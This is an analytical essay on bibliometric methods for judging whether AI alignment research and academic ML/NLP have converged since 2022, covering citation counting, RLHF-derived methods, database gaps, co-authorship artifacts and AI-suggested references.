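Academics extended RLHF as well as applying it. *InstructionCP* (2024) describes several methods that learn from preferences without necessarily training a separate reward model. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. It adjusts the language model directly, making the preferred answer in a pair more likely relative to the rejected one. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) needs only a label marking each answer as desirable or undesirable, not pairs of answers. Extending a method takes closer engagement than citing it, but nobody appears to have counted how often alignment papers cite these extensions.

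Alignment research at companies is widely cited. In Strauss and colleagues' sample, the six universities had 795 papers on safety and reliability and the five companies had 383. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received more citations for this work than any of the universities did, mostly for research on alignment and on testing models.

Strauss and colleagues used fractional counting, which divides credit for a paper among its authors' institutions. Suppose a paper with 100 citations has two authors from OpenAI, one from Stanford and one from Berkeley.

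| Institution | Authors | Citations, full counting | Citations, fractional counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2 | 100 | 50 |
| Stanford | 1 | 100 | 25 |
| Berkeley | 1 | 100 | 25 |
| Total | 4 | 300 | 100 |

Full counting turns 100 citations into 300 because it credits all 100 to each of the three institutions. Fractional counting divides the 100 among them, which makes it fairer for comparing institutions. But it hides collaboration, since OpenAI's 50 citations look the same as 50 citations to a paper it wrote alone.

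With credit divided this way, the companies' generative AI papers of all kinds averaged 78 citations each, and the universities' averaged 22. These averages don't show who cited the papers, so OpenAI's citations could come from NLP departments, rival companies or its own staff.

A single paper can greatly change a citation total. Strauss and colleagues note that their data appear to lack the InstructGPT paper, which had about 13,000 citations and only OpenAI authors. Adding it would raise OpenAI's total of 17,709 citations for all generative AI research by nearly three-quarters.

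Those 13,000 citations also give a rough idea of the paper's reach beyond the alignment community. The tracker of the three main machine learning conferences counted 2,328 safety papers from 2019 to mid-2026. Even if every one cited Ouyang and colleagues, more than 10,000 citations would have come from elsewhere. Some would be from alignment preprints, but the alignment community is too small to have written most of the citing papers, so most of the paper's readers must be outside it.

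In *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Huang (2026) came close to measuring whether papers like those that introduced RLHF connect fields. Huang named RLHF as one of a few contributions that reshaped NLP and AI, then studied citations among 36,113 submissions to ICLR from 2017 to 2025. After papers that Huang calls "topic bridges" were published, citations between their topics and other topics rose from an average of 242 a year to 849. However, ICLR grew enormously over the period, and the data exclude both founding papers on RLHF, which appeared at NeurIPS. Huang also grouped papers by topic, not by research community.

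### Using the tool without sharing the concern

A team may cite the InstructGPT paper because they used its recipe to train a customer-service chatbot, or because they worry that people won't be able to judge the work of systems more capable than themselves. Both citations count equally, but only the second reflects a concern of the alignment community.

For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read some of the citing papers closely. They began with four "seed papers", each with more than 1,000 citations: Christiano and colleagues, Ouyang and colleagues, and two from Anthropic. They then searched for papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited the seeds and concerned "value alignment", and found 576. They ranked these by citations, discarded papers that used the term only in passing, and kept 94. Two researchers read each paper and answered a set of questions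 about how it treated human values.

They found that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described values, and 82% treated preferences as a stand-in for values. The approach in 87% of the papers relied on utility maximisation, or choosing whatever scores highest on a single scale of value.

The way the papers were selected partly explains these shared assumptions. Smart and colleagues acknowledge that utility maximisation is built into RLHF, so a sample of papers that cite RLHF's founders was likely to contain a lot of it. The missing definitions also don't separate academics from the alignment community. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their method matched the preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not "human values" more broadly.

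The percentages are also less certain than they look. Smart and colleagues report that pairs of readers agreed about 85% of the time overall, but the 15 agreement figures they list average 70%. Readers agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values, with a Cohen's kappa of just 0.22.

The sample also can't show how many citing papers took up the alignment community's concerns. The search for "value alignment" would have missed most papers that used RLHF only as a training method. The researchers also limited the sample to save reading time, so they did not exclude all the other 482 papers for being superficial. They mention papers that present alignment as essential for avoiding catastrophe but don't say how many there were, which would have been the most useful count for judging convergence.

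Dönmez and Falenska (2026) surveyed NLP more broadly in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, searching 37,260 abstracts in ACL's archive from 2022 to 2025. Keywords and topic filters left 790 papers, and annotators judged that 497 of them focused on alignment. Dönmez and Falenska then analysed the 281 that dealt with both text and socially desirable behaviour, using software to sort them by topic.

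| How the papers approached alignment | Papers |
|---|---|
| Learning and optimising preferences | 75 |
| Values, morals and culture | 66 |
| Bias and fairness | 45 |
| Safety constraints, such as resisting misuse | 32 |
| Personalisation | 25 |
| Transfer between languages | 21 |
| Accuracy and consistency in dialogue | 17 |

None of these groups centres on AI escaping human control. NLP researchers seem to have taken the method and the word "alignment" and applied them largely to subjects their field already studied, such as bias, dialogue and differences between languages. When annotators labelled what each paper was trying to align, they most often chose "underspecified".

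The survey is weaker evidence about what NLP researchers ignore. It only included papers containing at least two keywords from a list that included "value", "moral", "feedback" and "preferences", so it could easily miss work on deception or oversight. Dönmez and Falenska also set aside 216 of the alignment papers before sorting the rest. Personalisation is also central to alignment if alignment means making AI do what its users want, and under that definition NLP researchers have adopted the field's goal as well as its method of learning from human preferences.

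### Do alignment researchers overlook older work on preferences?

*Alignment Gaps*, a 2024 forum post by an employee of the telecoms company Ericsson, argues that alignment preprints often fail to cite relevant peer-reviewed research because that research uses different terms. On preferences, the post points to computational social choice, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, as in voting. RLHF raises the same problem when the people judging a model's answers disagree.

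The post makes a similar complaint about AI safety via debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. The original preprint did not mention roughly two decades of academic research on formal rules for such arguments. Other researchers later used rules of this kind to make the proposal precise.

One reader replied that this was like asking why a paper on human psychology didn't cite research on mice. The reader thought researchers should know that neighbouring fields exist, but that an individual paper needn't discuss them all. The reader also doubted that papers on learning human values would often need a comparison with prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people weigh gains and losses. But KTO is based on prospect theory and named after Kahneman and Tversky.

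The post's author answered that nobody has to cite everything, and that it would be enough to do a quick search with similar keywords and add a sentence on why the older work does or doesn't apply. This is a modest demand, and the added sentence would let readers follow up a connection even when the authors had no use for it.

The post is based on what its author calls a quick scouting of the literature, with an admitted bias towards formal methods and less knowledge of machine learning, and it gives no count of missing citations. Christiano and colleagues are a clear counterexample for RL, since they discussed their academic predecessors in detail. The complaint is stronger for social choice, though that gap has begun to close. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) describes a growing line of research connecting social choice theory with RLHF, and uses a measure from that theory to evaluate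 alignment methods. How many ordinary RLHF papers cite this research is unknown.

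## What can these measures not detect?

A count of RLHF papers that cite social choice theory would miss any discussion of voting rules on LessWrong. It would also count a paper that builds on a voting rule the same as one that mentions it in passing. All citation and co-authorship studies have errors of this kind. These errors matter little in a before-and-after comparison if they stay constant, but several probably changed in size around 2022.

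### Work that the databases leave out

Researchers usually take citations from databases such as OpenAlex, Crossref and Semantic Scholar, which mainly cover journals, conferences and preprints. These databases seldom include forum posts or company blogs and never include internal company reports, so citations to any of these are usually missing from the data.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, looked for references to nonexistent papers by trying to match 111 million references to known titles. About 95% matched at the first attempt. Many of the others pointed to non-academic sources, so they used a language model to filter those out before continuing the search. This was sensible for their purpose, but the same filter would remove an academic's citation of an Alignment Forum post, which researchers studying convergence need to find.

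Even for ordinary papers, citation counts depend on the database. In *Beyond coauthorship*, Choi (2026) compared OpenAlex and Crossref citation counts for 120,323 papers on transportation. OpenAlex had the higher count for 59% of the papers and Crossref for 7%, and the two agreed on only 25%. Choi thinks the counts differ because the databases cover different citing works, and used the higher count for each paper.

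Authors are harder to trace than papers. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 1,746 papers from three NLP conferences in 2025. They matched 87% of the citations to a database record, but could connect the citing and cited authors through a chain of co-authors for only 26.5%. The alignment community has many early-career researchers and people in industry, and Liu, Chen and colleagues warn that their network underrepresents both groups.

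Leaving forum posts out of a database can bias a study in either direction. Academics' citations of those posts go uncounted, which makes the communities look further apart. Posts that link only to other posts are also missing, so the alignment work that remains may be the part most connected to outside research, which would make the communities look closer. Adding forum posts to the data and treating their links as references would reduce both errors.

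The databases also changed near the dividing line. OpenAlex moved away from Microsoft Academic Graph, an older database, at the end of 2021, and has since revised how it matches papers to authors. *Return of the solo author* (Matsui, 2026), a study of single-author papers, dealt with this partly by repeating its analysis on venues that the database covered continuously from 2018 to 2024. In that repeat analysis, the change in trend after 2022 shrank by about three-quarters in engineering. A study of alignment could run the same check, but it would have to leave out new venues, where some of the real contact between the fields may be taking place.

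### When forum posts become papers

Some alignment researchers have urged their colleagues to put their best posts on arXiv, where outsiders could find and cite them more easily. Google Scholar lists some forum posts, but it relies on hidden tags for a page's title, author and date. Without them, it may miss a post or list it under the wrong title.

Moving forum posts to arXiv would look like convergence even if nobody changed what they read. Suppose academic papers make 1,000 references a year, of which 990 go to academic work, two to alignment papers and eight to forum posts. The forum has 80 posts, none of which the database covers. Researchers then put 20 of the posts on arXiv, including every post that academics had cited. The next year, academics cite the same works.

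| What the database shows | Before the move | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment papers as a share of citable papers | 20 of 1,000 (2%) | 40 of 1,020 (3.9%) |
| Academics' references to alignment papers | 2 of 992 (0.2%) | 10 of 1,000 (1%) |
| Cross-citation ratio | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The citation count rises fivefold and the cross-citation ratio rises 2.5-fold. The ratio adjusts for the larger number of alignment papers, but not for the choice of posts that moved, which were the ones academics already cited. If researchers had picked 20 posts to move at random, the ratio would on average have stayed near 0.10.

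The posts that become arXiv papers are probably not a random selection. People have more reason to convert a post that has already attracted attention, and arXiv's moderators reject some submissions. They twice rejected Neel Nanda's analysis of grokking (a sudden late improvement in a network's performance during training), the second time after he had reformatted it as a paper. Converting a post can also mean adding a related-work section, which increases citations from alignment to academic ML. Some of those citations reflect new reading, and others are included because papers are expected to have them.

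The best remedy is to treat a post and its later paper as one work, dated by the post, and to count web links in reference lists for every year. The Alignment Forum posts that Kirchner and colleagues collected would be a good starting dataset for the years up to 2022.

### What does a citation mean?

Tahamtan and Bornmann (2019), in *What Do Citation Counts Measure?*, reviewed 41 studies published between 2006 and 2018 on why researchers cite. They describe two traditional theories. According to the normative theory, scientists cite mainly to credit their peers. According to the social-constructivist theory, they also cite to persuade readers, defend their claims and strengthen their own position. The studies found both kinds of reason, and a single citation can serve several purposes.

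Only a small share of citations indicate much influence. Tahamtan and Bornmann describe one sample of NLP papers in which 14.6% of citations were to work that the citing paper used or extended, and another in which 10.3% of references were influential. Estimates of how many citations are critical vary much more. A study of the humanities and social sciences in Taiwan classed 2.8% of citations as negative, while a study of 40 engineering papers classed 30% as critical.

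If about one citation in eight reflects real use, then about 100 of 800 citations from academic papers to alignment work would do so. A constant proportion would not distort the trend, but if reviewers started asking for courtesy citations, the total could rise quickly while the number of real uses stayed the same.

*What do citation counts measure?* (Bornmann and Daniel, 2008), an earlier review, reported evidence that motives for citing are not so random that citations are useless as a measure of impact. That is a reasonable defence of large totals, in which individual quirks mostly cancel out, but it does not hold if a whole community changes its citing habits.

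Software can sort citations by their apparent purpose. Early systems relied on linguistic features, such as words that signal a contrast. An early system from 2006 identified a citation's purpose with at least 75% accuracy, according to Tahamtan and Bornmann. Later systems used language models trained on scientific text, and *Can LLMs Predict Citation Intent?* (2025) tests general-purpose language models on the task.

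Liu and colleagues used a language model to label each citation "supporting", "contrasting" or "mentioning". Its input was the sentence containing the citation, the sentences before and after it, the section heading and the title of the citing paper. It labelled 21% of the human authors' citations supporting, 19% contrasting and 60% mentioning. Its labels agreed moderately with the majority label of three human annotators (Cohen's kappa of 0.60).

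The labels "supporting" and "contrasting" have limited value for measuring convergence. "Supporting" covers both a borrowed method and a finding that agrees with the paper's own. "Contrasting" includes baselines that a new method is meant to outperform, so an NLP paper that tests its method against one from the alignment community may engage with that work more closely than a paper that cites it only to agree. The number of times a paper mentions a work in its text is a simpler guide, and two studies of NLP papers in the review found it a strong sign of influence. Researchers could report citations that recur in the text separately from those that appear once, and check a sample from each year by hand.

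Citations also depend on whom authors know. *Citation proximus* (Kozlowski, Pradier and colleagues, 2025) examined 264,436 citations between papers in American economics. In nearly 20% of these citations, the two papers shared an author, although such pairs were a negligible share of all pairs of papers. Close ties in the co-authorship network predicted citations better than any other factor measured, though only slightly better than textual similarity.

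Co-authorship can itself lead to more citations, so a rise in both is not two independent signs of convergence. If an NLP professor writes one paper with a team at Redwood Research, both sides may cite that paper and each other's work for years. These citations may reflect real influence, but they show little about whether alignment research has reached academics who don't know anyone in the alignment community. Excluding citations between past co-authors would help answer that question.

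### Contact that leaves no joint paper

Co-authorship data miss reading, peer review and conversation, as well as advice and supervision. Acknowledgments record some of this contact, and a study could extract the names of the people thanked, although researchers differ in how readily they thank others.

Joint papers also appear long after contact begins. Choi uses his own career as an example. In 2019 he was a doctoral student, five co-authorship steps from Lijun Sun, another transportation researcher. He joined Sun's laboratory in 2022, and their first joint paper appeared in 2024. A network ending in 2023 would have shown no tie between them, even though they had been working together for a year. For the same reason, current data probably understate contact between alignment researchers and academics who began working together recently.

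### People who change jobs

In co-authorship data, a hire can look like a collaboration between communities. For example, a doctoral student might write a paper with two NLP professors in 2020, join Anthropic's alignment team in 2023 and write a paper there with two colleagues. The data would link the two groups through her, even though she never worked with both at once. The number of ties a study finds between the communities, and the year it finds them in, depend on how it labels her.

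| How the study labels the student | Ties between communities in 2020 | Ties between communities after 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| By her current job, for all years | 2 | 0 |
| By her job before 2022, for all years | 0 | 2 |
| By her job at the time of each paper | 0 | 0 |

Applying researchers' current labels to their earlier papers makes the two communities look well connected before 2022 and hides any later convergence. Fixing the labels before 2022 avoids this error, but an academic whom an alignment team later hires still counts as an academic, so their work there keeps registering as convergence. Labelling researchers by their job at the time of each paper avoids both errors but misses what they bring with them when they move from one community to the other.

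None of these rules is right for every purpose, so a study could report all three and also count the moves in each direction. If many people leave universities for alignment teams and few go back, the alignment community may be gaining academic skills while universities lose people who might have taught the subject.

### Split and merged names

Databases also misidentify authors. Splitting one person into two can break a path between communities, and merging two people with the same name can create a bridge author who does not exist. One false merger could have a large effect on betweenness, because many shortest paths might run through the invented person.

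Choi found that OpenAlex had split Lijun Sun into five authors, and corrected the error. He then looked for similar errors among prolific authors and found 164 possible cases. Even if all were real, correcting them would have added at most about 123 ties to a network of 83,035. He was more worried that OpenAlex might have merged different people into one author, especially those with common East Asian surnames and no ORCID, a personal identifier for researchers. Only 57% of authors had an ORCID.

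Choi's spot checks found no misattributed papers among the 30 most central authors. Such checks take little work, and a study of alignment could check its leading bridge authors by hand too. It would also have to account for the pseudonyms that many people use on the alignment community's forums. Someone who writes forum posts under one name and conference papers under another would appear as two people, which would hide a link between the forums and academia.

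### References suggested by AI

Until ChatGPT's release, it was fairly safe to assume that a person had chosen each reference. In *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025) took 166 papers from AAAI, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, replaced the citations in their introductions with anonymous markers, and asked GPT-4 to suggest references without searching the web. About 64% of the suggested references existed. Their median citation count was 1,326 higher than that of the original references, and the preference for highly cited papers remained after adjustment for age, venue and other factors.

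Authors who rely on such suggestions would cite RLHF's founding papers more often and little-known work from either community less often. Cross-citation could rise because a few alignment papers are famous. Recalculating the ratio without the most-cited 1% of papers would show whether a rise extended beyond those papers.

Liu and colleagues ran a similar test with six newer models, asking each to rewrite a missing citation sentence and choose the works to cite. Among the citations the researchers could place in the co-authorship network, human authors cited themselves or a direct co-author 7% to 10% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 1.6% for the models. Contrasting citations made up 11% to 17% of the models' citations and 19% of people's. Giving one of the models live web search hardly changed its tone.

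If researchers let models choose some of their references, their citations will spread beyond their own circle even if their reading does not. The effect may be modest. Suppose people cite within their close circle 8% of the time and models 1% of the time, and models choose a fifth of all references. The overall share is then

$$0.8 \times 8\% + 0.2 \times 1\% = 6.6\%$$

That is a drop of about a sixth. Many of the more distant authors would still belong to the same community, so the effect on citations between alignment and academic ML could be smaller. The experiment also shows what models suggest without human involvement, whereas researchers can reject those suggestions.

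Invented references are direct evidence that some authors do not check the references they cite. Zhao and colleagues estimated how common they are from the rise in unmatched references above the level before language models, which excludes ordinary typing and matching errors. They estimated that invented references made up about 0.39% of references on arXiv by August 2025, with the steepest growth from mid-2024. In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) found invented references in papers that had passed peer review at leading conferences.

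An invented reference has almost no direct effect on a citation network, because there is no paper for it to point to. The real references in the same paper matter more. Zhao and colleagues found that the real references in papers with invented ones were to more prominent authors than the references in similar papers. They consider this suggestive evidence that models had recommended some of the real references too.

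Invented references may soon disappear even if researchers keep citing papers without checking them. arXiv now threatens a one-year ban for authors whose papers show clear signs of unchecked AI output. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, found that specialised academic search tools almost never invent references, because they retrieve real papers. He writes that the remaining errors are small mistakes in the details and real papers cited for claims they do not support. A study that checked only whether the cited papers existed would miss the second kind of error.

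### Will AI replace co-authors?

AI may also be changing the number of people who write a paper together. Matsui analysed more than 300 million works in OpenAlex and found that the long decline in single-author papers slowed, stopped or reversed after late 2022 in 23 of 26 fields. In computer science the annual trend rose by about 1.7 percentage points. The change also appeared among researchers who had previously published only with others, and their solo papers were on subjects similar to those of their joint work. Matsui suggests that language models are doing some of the writing, coding and data analysis that co-authors used to do.

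The effect on homophily, the share of ties within a community, depends on which co-authors the models replace. Suppose a network has 90 ties within communities and 10 between them, so homophily is 90%. If professors use models for coding that their students would have done, and 20 ties within communities disappear, homophily falls to 87.5%. The communities appear to converge although no one has gained a new co-author. If researchers use a model in place of a specialist from the other community, and five ties between communities disappear, homophily rises to about 95%.

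Matsui doesn't claim to have shown that AI caused the change. Other things happened at the same time, including the end of the pandemic, and single-author papers are still a small minority. The effect on alignment and academic ML may therefore be slight. Comparing two other fields over the same years, such as NLP and computer vision, would help separate general effects of AI from a change specific to alignment. If citations between those fields rose as much as citations between alignment and academic ML, there would be little reason to attribute the rise to a merger.

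### Similar work by people who have never collaborated

Co-authorship and citation networks miss people who work on the same problem without any connection to one another, but comparing texts can reveal them. Choi turned transportation papers into lists of numbers, much as Kirchner and colleagues had done with alignment research. He then averaged each author's lists, added information about topics and journals, and compared the authors.

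Choi grouped the authors into 23 communities by similarity of work and 172 by co-authorship. The two groupings matched poorly, with a normalized mutual information of 0.23 on a scale where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they are identical. Choi suggests that geography was one reason. For example, researchers who study road surfaces work on very similar problems but collaborate mostly within North America, Europe, China or the Middle East.

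Choi calls two people "phantom collaborators" if one is among the 20 authors whose work most resembles the other's, but they are at least three steps apart in the co-authorship network. For example, John Lee in Wisconsin and Natasha Merat in Leeds both studied how people interact with automated vehicles, and published their first joint paper in 2021. Using only papers from before 2020, Choi identified 433,988 such pairs, of which 638 had published together by 2025. That is only 0.15%, but it is about 33 times the rate for random pairs, and 17 times the rate for random pairs weighted toward prolific authors.

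Phantom collaborators, researchers who do similar work but have not written together, would be a sign of duplicated effort between alignment and NLP, especially if they also did not cite each other. If mechanistic interpretability researchers reinvented probing, as some have complained, there should have been many such pairs around 2023. Counting the pairs each year, and checking how many later cited each other or wrote together, would test both that complaint and the belief that things have improved.

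Similar texts do not prove duplication, because two teams may knowingly divide a problem, or one may be checking the other's results. The method can also miss duplication when the communities use different words for the same idea, which was the main complaint in *Alignment Gaps*. A reader would have to examine the closest pairs and decide whether the later paper repeated the earlier one.

Similarity scores also depend on technical choices. In Choi's data, two random papers had a typical similarity of 0.83 out of 1 because all the papers were about transportation. After he removed what they had in common, the figure fell to about zero. The model he used, SPECTER2, was also trained partly on which papers cite each other. Kozlowski and colleagues avoided an earlier model of this type for that reason. If citations help determine similarity scores, those scores can't independently explain citations.

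They instead used a general language model and estimated how text similarity, distance between co-authors and the cited authors' fame each affected the chance of a citation. A study of alignment could add a term for community. In simplified form, if $P$ is the probability that one paper cites another,

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = b_0 + b_1(\text{similarity}) + b_2(\text{closeness}) + b_3(\text{fame}) + b_4(\text{same community})$$

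The coefficient $b_4$ measures how much authors favour their own community among papers that are equally similar, socially close and famous. A value of 1.4 means belonging to the same community multiplies the odds of a citation by about four, and 0.7 means it doubles them. A fall from 1.4 to 0.7 after 2022 would be much better evidence of convergence than a rise in shared topics. But members of a community are close partly because they belong to it, so adjusting for closeness hides some of the separation. The model should be run with and without the closeness term.

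### Asking the researchers

Surveys and interviews can show what people read but didn't cite, why they cited something, and whether they avoided a collaboration or never thought of it. Tahamtan and Bornmann reviewed several such studies. Interviews with 32 French chemists identified only 20 purely social references out of 1,410. In a survey of 87 researchers, knowing the authors accounted for about 24% of the reasons for trusting a source. Six computer scientists and six sociologists told an interviewer that where they were publishing influenced whom they cited. If the same is true in alignment, a researcher could start citing more NLP papers just because they were submitting to an ACL conference.

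Answers can also be combined with network data. *A Small World of Citations?* did this for 16 researchers. It found some correlation between collaboration and citation, but no strong or reliable link between social ties and citations overall. With so few people, the study could easily have missed such a link. Kozlowski and colleagues later found a strong one in a far larger sample, although they measured social ties only through co-authorship.

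An interviewer could go through the reference list of a recent alignment or machine learning paper with its lead author and ask how they found each work, whether they read it, and what they would have done differently without it. They could also ask which forum posts or NLP papers influenced the project but were not cited. Even 50 interviews, divided between the two communities, would give a rough estimate of how much contact the citation data miss.

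People may not remember where an idea came from, and few will volunteer that they cited a paper without reading it or let a chatbot choose it. Those who agree to an interview may also be unusually interested in the other community. The biggest problem is that nobody appears to have asked these questions before 2022. Researchers can still reconstruct the 2021 citation network, but an interviewer today would have to rely on people's memories of what they read five years ago.
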